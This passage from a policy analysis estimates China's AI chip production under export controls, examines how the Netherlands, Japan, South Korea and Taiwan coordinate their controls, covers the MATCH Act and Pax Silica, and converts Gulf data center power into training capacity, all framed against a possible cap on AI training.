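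Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. They also think that Chinese developers publicize prototypes partly to attract funding, and that Beijing may want to convince Washington that US controls are pointless. Such announcements are therefore weak evidence about when a factory will have a usable machine.

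Chinese DUV machines could matter sooner, because they would let SMIC expand without ASML. China has begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC needs for advanced chips, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Huawei is paying for much of this work and pressing SMIC to use the results. But the main machine contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times investigation described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). China probably can't build many of these machines until it can make the lenses.

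### Why memory is the tightest limit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits China's AI chip production more than lithography does. Patel and colleagues noted that during trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to loosen its controls on HBM, not on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. By Patel and colleagues' count, China obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Huawei also used a shell company to get more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, in violation of American controls. These two stockpiles supplied most of Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025.

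HBM is hard to make because each stack contains eight or more memory dies with thousands of tiny connections running through them, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers had a 90 percent chance of success, only 43 percent of the stacks would work. In late October 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation, within two months. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT would therefore get only about a third as much usable memory from the same number of wafers. Mass production could begin in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

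Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by designing the 950PR, one version of its 950 chip, around slower memory that Chinese factories can supply. Epoch AI estimates the following mix of chips for 2026. The last column counts a 910C as 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as half of one.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
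| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM thus accounts for only about a seventh of the computing power, and even that estimate may be too high. Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without saying who made it.

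With its slower memory, the 950PR suits the part of inference in which a model reads its input, because that takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. It is much worse for writing the answer, which depends more on memory speed. Chinese developers could use the 950PR to read and other chips to write, but they would still need some HBM.

By 2028 memory should limit Huawei less, and the weakness of its processors should limit it more. Epoch AI breaks down the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

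gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing per gigabyte of HBM

For 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or almost 200. For 2028 it is 11 × 9, or about 100. CXMT should have far more HBM by then, but Nvidia's chips will do much more work with each gigabyte.

### Estimates of Chinese output

Estimates for 2025 agree fairly well, but those for 2026 differ by a factor of more than six. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) gives a median case and a deliberately high one. JP Morgan's figures, as reported by 3DTested, count dies that Huawei gets from Chinese factories and exclude those from TSMC. The table converts all figures to H100-equivalents at the same rates as before, counting each JP Morgan die as half a 910C.

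| Estimate for Huawei | 2025 | 2026 | Main assumption about 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, median | 320,000 | 650,000 | One million chips, half of them 910Cs |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high | 640,000 | 1.3 million | Two million chips, half of them 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues | 580,000 | 200,000 to 240,000 | Foreign HBM runs out, and CXMT makes about 2 million stacks |
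| JP Morgan | 240,000 to 260,000 | 320,000 to 340,000 | Only dies made in China count |
| Epoch AI | 580,000 | 880,000 | Some foreign HBM remains, and half the chips use slower memory |

Epoch AI counts about 800,000 chips for 2025, almost the same number as Patel and colleagues, so the table applies the same assumed mix of chip models to both.

The estimates for 2026 differ mainly in their assumptions about memory. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall by more than half once the stockpile was gone. They considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei used it anyway, and Epoch AI estimates that chips with slower memory account for more than 40 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026. A coalition that controls one component should expect its target to redesign chips around the shortage, even if the result is worse.

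Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, design AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's domestic production, which would bring the national total for 2026 to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Huawei's chips also perform worse than their specifications suggest, partly because of software. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, rather than the 80 percent its specifications imply. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete the run and went back to Nvidia chips. Chinese developers have a strong reason to fix such problems, so this handicap may shrink faster than the memory shortage.

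The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the companies' published plans implied a seventeenfold gap by late 2027. Even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by then, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei has since moved up part of its schedule. It now plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960 was previously due at the end of 2027. But Huawei also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). An earlier release will add little computing power if there isn't enough memory for the new chips.

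Some bank analysts are much more optimistic about China. Bernstein expects the country's supply of AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028, at $91 billion against $88 billion, according to Aigazine. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026. At Huawei's 2026 price per unit of computing, $91 billion would buy about 6.7 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and more if prices fell. That would be a large increase, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that year.

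China could meet its own demand for AI chips and still be far behind, because demand here means what Chinese companies are likely to spend. Index.vn reports that Morgan Stanley expects China to supply 76 percent of its own AI chips by 2030, in a market worth $51 billion. That is about $39 billion of Chinese chips, less than half of what Bernstein expects for 2028. The 76 percent figure sounds optimistic partly because Morgan Stanley assumes a small market.

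### Whether export controls slow China down or speed it up

The first Trump administration mostly restricted individual Chinese companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration's controls of October 2022 went much further. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, they were meant to deny China high-end chips, the tools to make its own, and the components it would need to build those tools.

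Supporters point to the gap with Nvidia as proof that the controls worked. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM for every available advanced die. That is about 4 million H100-equivalents, over four times Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei will produce. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because SMIC would have had to give up other products to make so many dies.

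Huawei's success up to 2025 owed a good deal to evading US export controls, so it is weaker evidence of what China can make alone. Critics say the controls created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) notes that TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 in 2019. After the United States cut off that supply, Huawei moved production to mainland China and was soon selling improved versions. ITIF cites the 910C as an example of how quickly China was catching up, but a teardown of that chip found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

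Both sides may be partly right, because a ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei customers, while a ban on selling chipmaking equipment and memory limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. China could easily have less computing power today, but a more independent chip industry in 2030, than it would have had without the controls. The Chinese government also protects Huawei by keeping out American chips that the US government would allow, so China's own policy is partly responsible for the outcome.

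Neither view comes with an exact forecast, but existing forecasts show roughly what each would lead one to expect:

| | The controls mainly hold China back | The controls mainly speed up substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2028 | About 1 million H100-equivalents from Huawei with Chinese HBM | Nearly 7 million or more from all Chinese companies, enough to meet domestic demand |
| Output in 2030 | No more than 12 to 18 million from Huawei | More than that, with chips left over to export |
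| Lithography in 2030 | DUV machines only, with many exposures per layer | EUV machines beginning mass production |

The first column comes from Epoch AI, whose 2030 figure is a rough calculation based on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. Epoch assumes that China will process 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30 percent of them to HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. CXMT and its competitors could easily fall short of this.

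Even the lower forecast for 2028, one million H100-equivalents, would be enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP. The 120,000 that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 would allow three runs of 10^26, or hundreds at MIRI's limit of 10^24. Export controls can probably keep Chinese chipmakers behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade, but China could still make enough chips to exceed any of the proposed caps.

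CXMT's yields will be the best early sign of which forecast is closer. If they rise from 20 or 30 percent toward SK Hynix's 70 percent, and if CXMT devotes 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027, as Epoch AI's model assumes, memory will soon stop being the main constraint. Teardowns of Huawei's 950DT and 960DT will show whether the company still depends on foreign memory. In lithography, the sign to watch for is SMIC making AI chips in volume on Chinese DUV machines with Chinese lenses.

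China was subsidizing chipmaking before the controls began, so rapid growth wouldn't by itself show that the controls caused it. A fairer test would compare technologies that the United States restricts with similar ones that it doesn't. An early example is the machines that bond stacked chips together, which China can import freely and has bought in growing numbers. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch supplier, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Naura, a Chinese company, nevertheless unveiled its own version in March 2026. If Chinese factories switch to Naura's machines while they can still buy Besi's, China would probably have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls too.

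## Whether the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan stay aligned

Chinese chipmakers would face a much smaller shortage of machines and memory if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan let their companies sell to them freely. All four have helped keep the most advanced chip technology from China, though often later and less strictly than the United States wanted. Their ability to refuse has been limited because American law already applies to much of what their companies make.

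### How American law reaches foreign companies

The foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad, has several versions, each for particular goods and buyers. A South Korean exporter would work through roughly these steps:

1. Check whether the product, a chip inside it or the factory that made it depends on American technology or software that the rule lists.
2. Check whether the rule covers this type of product and this buyer or destination.
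3. Look for an exemption.
4. If there is none, get a license from the US Commerce Department, even if the product never enters the United States.

The United States used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the approach to chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the package included two new versions of the rule and 140 additions to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. The new versions cover equipment containing any integrated circuit, wherever it came from, because American technology is so common in chip production, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2024). An etching machine designed and built in South Korea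 can therefore need an American license because of an ordinary controller chip inside it.

The equipment rules exempt exports from listed countries, and a country can also qualify by adopting controls equivalent to the American ones. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* reproduces the official list, which includes the Netherlands and Japan, along with Australia, Canada and much of Europe, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

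The exemption gives Washington something to bargain with. If a government refuses to write its own controls, American officials, rather than its own, may decide on its companies' licenses. In 2024 the Biden administration reportedly warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that it might apply the rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment. Both countries later tightened their controls and kept their exemptions.

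American law also applies to people. In its first broad controls on China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required "U.S. persons" to get a license before supporting the production of certain chips there. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers within days. A year later the bureau exempted Americans who work for companies based in closely allied countries.

The companies have a lot of business to lose in China. These approximate shares come from their financial reports for 2024:

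| Company | China's share of sales | What China can't freely buy from it |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 36% | EUV machines and the better DUV machines |
| Tokyo Electron | About 40% | Equipment for advanced chips |
| Samsung | About 30% | HBM |
| SK Hynix | About 25% | HBM |
| TSMC | 11% | Advanced AI processors |

Most of these sales were of unrestricted products, so a company can obey the controls and still earn a lot in China. Tokyo Electron's figure is for the fiscal year ending March 2025. Samsung's is for the parent company alone and includes phones and other electronics.

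### The Netherlands

The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, when it let ASML's export license lapse under American pressure. Since September 2023 the company has needed a Dutch license to export its better immersion DUV machines. A year later the government extended this requirement to two older models that only the United States had been restricting, and in April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment.

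According to Euronext, the two governments agree that China should not get the tools for making AI chips, but disagree about selling and servicing less advanced equipment. Lithography machines need regular repairs and adjustments to keep their patterns aligned, so a ban on servicing could reduce production at existing factories, while a ban on sales limits only new ones. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls it a major gap that American toolmakers may not service advanced Chinese factories while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even for machines they could no longer sell.

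ASML depends less on China than it did two years ago. It expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from there, and demand for AI chips gave it record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter, as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. This should make tighter controls easier for the Dutch government to accept, but the government has become more openly critical of Washington, largely because it wants to decide on export controls itself.

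The Dutch have also seen how China can retaliate. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and other products, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, a change that covered Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government issued an order that let it block decisions at the company, saying it feared that the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages about 70 percent of the company's chips, and carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch suspended the order after seven weeks.

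Wingtech later sued Nexperia and three of its executives under China's anti-foreign sanctions law. It is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in compensation and the return of full control of the company, according to World Trade Scanner's *Dutch Trade Minister to Visit China Amid ASML Export Curbs* (2026). Nexperia's chips aren't used to train AI, but China can evidently retaliate by restricting supplies of very cheap parts as well as rare earths.

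### Japan

Since July 2023, Japanese companies have needed a license to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including machines for lithography, etching, cleaning and film deposition. The rules require individual licenses for exports to all but 42 friendly countries and territories, and don't mention China by name. In 2024 the government added a few more technologies, such as electron microscopes for examining chips.

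ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan both make immersion DUV machines, so each country's controls depend on the other's. If only one country restricted the machines, China could buy from the other, although Nikon sells far fewer than ASML and a factory can't switch suppliers quickly.

Japan has reason to fear both Chinese retaliation and China itself. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify Japanese military action. China responded with several economic measures, and in January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of goods that could strengthen the Japanese military. Such pressure makes export controls more expensive for Japanese companies. But it also makes a government warier of selling China advanced equipment, so Chinese pressure may do more than American persuasion to hold the coalition together.

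### South Korea

South Korea has mostly followed American rules instead of writing its own restrictions on China. The American controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) apply to Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule. The two companies are still allowed to sell ordinary memory to China, and Chinese customers buy a lot of it.

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China. Samsung makes a third or more of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM, the main working memory of computers, in Wuxi. These plants need American equipment, which the October 2022 US controls would have cut off. The United States first gave both companies a one-year exemption, then in 2023 allowed them to bring in approved equipment indefinitely. In August 2025 it announced that this permission would end on December 31. Shortly before that date, it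 granted new permission for 2026 only.

Washington can ask for something each year when the permission comes up for renewal. But it probably can't fully carry out a threat to withhold permission, because closing the plants in China would raise memory prices for American companies too.

The best customers for HBM are American, so SK Hynix and Samsung lose little by not selling it to China while demand is this strong. If the AI market slumped and left them with unsold memory, the controls would cost them much more.

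### Taiwan

The most serious known failure of the controls on processors happened at TSMC. Through a shell company, Huawei obtained enough dies there for about 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs, with the computing power of nearly 1.2 million H100s. That is slightly more than all the AI chips China is expected to make in 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a rule in January telling chip factories and packaging companies how to check their customers. TSMC must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer ordered it or a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be one. The shell company would have had much more trouble under these rules, because a customer's statement is no longer enough to overcome that presumption.

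In June 2025, Taiwan's government added Huawei, SMIC and about 600 other entities to its list of restricted buyers. Taiwanese companies need government approval before exporting listed technology to any of them. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei years earlier, so the change mattered more for smaller firms that sell materials, equipment and help with building factories.

Taiwan has the strongest security reasons to cooperate, and TSMC has less at stake in China than the other companies. The main friction is with the United States, which wants TSMC to make more of its chips there. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. Some Taiwanese worry that the United States will have less reason to defend the island once it can make the chips at home.

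### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers think the allies have moved too slowly. In April, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, announced the MATCH Act, which would press the allies to match American controls. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the Senate version, says in a release from Senate Democrats that front companies make it easy to evade restrictions on individual Chinese companies, and that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their foreign competitors.

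The bill would ban exports of all immersion DUV equipment to China, according to Bits&Chips. Tom's Hardware reports that federal agencies would have 60 days to identify the equipment and factories covered, and the Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate matching controls, mainly with the Netherlands and Japan. If a country didn't agree, the United States would impose its own restrictions.

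On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). His was the last approval needed from the lawmakers negotiating the package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Negotiators had replaced the original ban on servicing with a weaker rule, under which ASML would have to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for more than 50 years.

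Estimates of the MATCH Act's cost to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JPMorgan analysts expect the act to reduce ASML's revenue by about 10 percent, as Pascoe (2026) reports in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*. That is about half of what the company expects to earn in China this year. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. ASML has an interest in saying so, but Huawei is already paying for Chinese DUV machines and would have more reason to if ASML's were no longer available.

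The Dutch government's objections have grown sharper. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warned against "cooperation by force". By November the government was calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026)), and Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Dutch members of parliament have since written to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten is seeking European support (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)).

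By allowing chip sales to China, the United States makes its demands on allies harder to accept. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that in December 2025 the State Department defended licensed chip exports to China while announcing a new supply-chain partnership with allies. A Dutch minister could fairly object to ASML giving up sales of older machines while Nvidia earns billions from chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, also in the defense package, would partly address this objection by banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

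The MATCH Act would probably tighten chip denial. ASML can't easily defy it, because its most advanced machines need light sources made in California. But an agreement to limit AI would also need Dutch officials to cooperate by sharing sales records, helping inspectors trace machines and accepting limits on AI at home. They may be less willing to do this for a US government that has just overruled them.

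### Pax Silica and limits on AI

But Sjoerdsma also joined Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition led by the US State Department, during the trip on which he lobbied against the MATCH Act. The Government of the Netherlands (2026) described the coalition as a way to strengthen Dutch economic security and the country's role in the chip industry.

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Japan and South Korea were among the original seven. Some accounts count more founders because other governments attended the first meeting or signed soon afterwards. Taiwan attended as a guest, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) did not list it as a member in June.

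MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, calls the Pax Silica declaration non-binding. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the text, which is mostly about investment, secure supplies and trusted technology. The signatories recognize the importance of "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", but they don't promise to adopt any particular export control, and the text doesn't mention limits on AI.

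The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, a separate text from June 2026 published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation" and easier access to computing power. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Brussels Report (2026) adds that Helberg wants the initiative to offer an alternative to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. The 35 governments that signed the statement could still regulate AI later, but it's hard to see them as the beginnings of a coalition for a training cap.

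Some of the chip-supplying partners regulate AI more than the American government does. The EU's AI Act applies in the Netherlands. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of very large models. Japan's 2025 law relies mainly on encouragement and has no penalties. None of these laws caps training, but a government that already requires developers to report on their models would have less to set up if it decided to impose a cap.

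A cap could hurt the partners far more through lost chip sales than through lost AI models, because they have few frontier developers. China provided 11 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, while high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, provided 51 percent. If a restriction on AI halved that category, TSMC would lose about a quarter of its revenue, more than twice what it would lose by leaving China completely. A cap that allowed tool AI and heavy use of existing models would reduce chip sales much less, and perhaps hardly at all. But the countries that supply chips have stronger commercial reasons to resist limits on AI than to resist export controls.

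The partners might accept such limits if they could share in the benefits of the AI that remained, but recent American policy gives them some reason to doubt that they could. Temporary export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to The National. That included people in the countries that supply the chips, so the partners have seen that they can lose access to American AI at short notice.

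### If one supplier left

A coalition can lose control of a technology even if every government stays in it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which could add restrictions only by unanimous agreement. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The companies misdescribed the equipment to get it past officials, and allied governments learned of the sale only when a whistleblower reported it several years later. The United States punished both firms but couldn't get the machines back. Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter for other reasons, so experts still disagree about how much the sale mattered.

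If a whole government stopped cooperating, the effect would depend on what its companies make. These are rough judgments:

| Partner that leaves | What China would gain first | When it could affect AI chip output |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | HBM for processors China can already make | Within months |
| Taiwan | Better processors from TSMC | Within a year |
| Netherlands | More DUV machines and servicing, and later perhaps EUV | After one to several years |
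| Japan | More production equipment and Nikon's DUV machines | After one to several years |

South Korea could do the most damage quickly, by supplying China with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The HBM that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 alone was enough for about 875,000 Ascend 910Cs. With unlimited HBM, Huawei might make about 3 million more H100-equivalents a year, enough to train more than nine models of 10^27 FLOP at once. Lithography machines take much longer to have an effect, because a chipmaker has to install them and then learn to use them well.

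An open break is unlikely, since each partner needs the others. SK Hynix needs American equipment, Nvidia needs SK Hynix's memory, and TSMC needs ASML's machines. A partner is more likely to apply the controls loosely, by approving licenses generously, adopting new American rules a year late or not looking hard for front companies. The United States would find this harder to punish than an open refusal, and a few hundred diverted chips would be enough to exceed a cap as strict as MIRI's.

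### A conflict over Taiwan

War would disrupt the coalition much more suddenly, because most of TSMC's chip production and advanced packaging is in Taiwan. China could stop production without invading. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a long blockade could leave the factories without enough electricity.

China probably couldn't take over TSMC's production. The factories depend on foreign chemicals, spare parts and technical support, and ASML can reportedly disable its EUV machines remotely. TSMC's Arizona factories, Samsung and Intel could make some processors, but replacing Taiwan's output would take years.

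The American lead would last for a while. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and the shares by country haven't changed, about 36 million are in the United States and 5 million in China. If no new chips reached the United States and none wore out, China would need 31 years to catch up by adding 1 million H100-equivalents a year. It would need less than five years if it added 7 million a year, the rate Bernstein's optimistic forecast implies for 2028. But China might not reach either rate in wartime if Japan and the Netherlands stopped supplying its factories.

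A restriction on AI would fare worse. The coalition would have few new chips to offer countries that accepted the limit, and China would be very unlikely to admit inspectors during a war. Both sides would also want military AI and could train it on the chips they already had. Japan and South Korea, which host American forces, might cooperate more closely with the United States or try to stay out of the fighting. The choice would be harder for South Korea, whose companies have large factories in China and which has a hostile North Korea on its border.

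Chip controls could also make a war over Taiwan slightly more likely. As long as China can buy TSMC's best chips, it would lose them if a war stopped the factories. Once controls cut off that supply, stopping the factories would hurt the United States more than China. A Chinese leader who expected AI to decide the balance of power and saw no other way to slow the United States down might find that attractive. The wider economic damage would still be enormous, and Beijing's claim to Taiwan is far older than the competition over AI. An agreement that limited both American and Chinese training would remove some of the temptation.

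## Gulf data centers as a new place for large-scale computing

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia make no advanced chips, so neither could disrupt chip production as Taiwan or the Netherlands could. They matter to an AI restriction because they are good places to put chips. Their state funds can pay for data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars, and they have plenty of energy and empty land. If a restriction left them out, developers in member states could move large training runs there.

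The UAE and Saudi Arabia also have ties to both the United States and China. The UAE hosts American troops, and Washington lets American companies sell chips to both Gulf countries. But Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defense technology, and Saudi companies such as the oil producer Aramco have spoken openly about using DeepSeek's models (Fortune, 2025).

### Planned and working capacity

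The UAE has the largest single project, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. The American and Emirati presidents attended its unveiling in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. At full capacity, it could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the Emirati president's brother, controls G42.

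The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Its first 200 megawatts (MW) are due in 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still listed them as expected in late October, and IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described them on November 17 as "supposed to be live this year". Stargate UAE therefore probably had nothing running by mid-November.

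Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund launched in May 2025. Humain plans more than 6 GW of capacity in the country, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data center projects move ahead despite the risks of war* (2026). It has announced up to 500 MW with NVIDIA, another 500 MW with AMD, and a data center of more than 500 MW with xAI. These plans may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total.

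Much less computing capacity is running than is planned. Middle East AI News describes Humain's running cluster of Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips as a small part of its plans, which include up to 600,000 Nvidia chips split between Saudi Arabia and the United States. Humain has also been serving customers with AMD chips since August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Installation of the next chips, up to 84 MW from Nvidia, is due to begin in the last quarter of 2026.

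| Project | Planned | Working in late 2026 | Owner or leader | Known partners and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW, of which Stargate UAE is 1 GW | Probably none by mid-November; 200 MW due by year-end | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank |
| Humain's Saudi data centers | More than 6 GW | Some Nvidia and AMD systems, a small part of the plan | Public Investment Fund, with Aramco | xAI, the cloud company Nebius, an unnamed American customer |

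A data center's grid connection can supply far more power than its chips use. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes a November loan agreement between a Saudi state fund and Humain, in which Aramco owns a 49 percent stake. The fund will lend Humain up to $293 million for chips that use about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW. An analyst who estimated Humain's computing power from its grid connection could therefore overstate it fortyfold.

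Much of the Gulf's capacity will serve American companies. In October, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 MW in Humain's plan were for an unnamed American customer. Nebius will be the first customer at a campus that Humain plans in Neom, a development in northwestern Saudi Arabia, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). An American law that bound developers wherever they worked could cover the American tenants without help from the Saudi or Emirati government, but it wouldn't cover models that G42 or Humain trained for themselves.

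### Chip licenses

In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain's running cluster suggests that some of the chips have arrived, but the total delivered to either company is unclear.

Since July 10, 2026, the UAE's government agencies, the Emirati company G42 and its cloud business Core42 have been able to receive advanced AI chips without a U.S. license. Eight American companies operating in the UAE can do the same: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, another Emirati company. The rule sets no maximum number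 of chips.

Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment as the UAE (Freifeld (2026), *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if the US offers other Gulf states similar terms (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026)).

### From megawatts to training runs

Humain's 84 MW expansion gives a basis for converting power into chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the company expects to install about 27,000 chips, or about 3.1 kilowatts (kW) for each. This is more than the chip itself uses, because servers and networks need power too. A GB300 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so it counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. If Stargate UAE used only GB300s at the same power per chip, then

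chips = 1,000,000 kW ÷ 3.1 kW = about 320,000

H100-equivalents = 320,000 × 2.5 = about 800,000

That is nearly as much computing power as that of all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The last column below shows the largest model that each amount of capacity could train in 90 days, at the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier.

| Capacity | GB300 chips | H100-equivalents | Largest 90-day run (FLOP) |
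|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW, Humain's chip loan | 8,000 | 20,000 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 84 MW, Humain's expansion | 27,000 | 68,000 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 200 MW, the first part of Stargate UAE | 65,000 | 160,000 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 1 GW, all of Stargate UAE | 320,000 | 800,000 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
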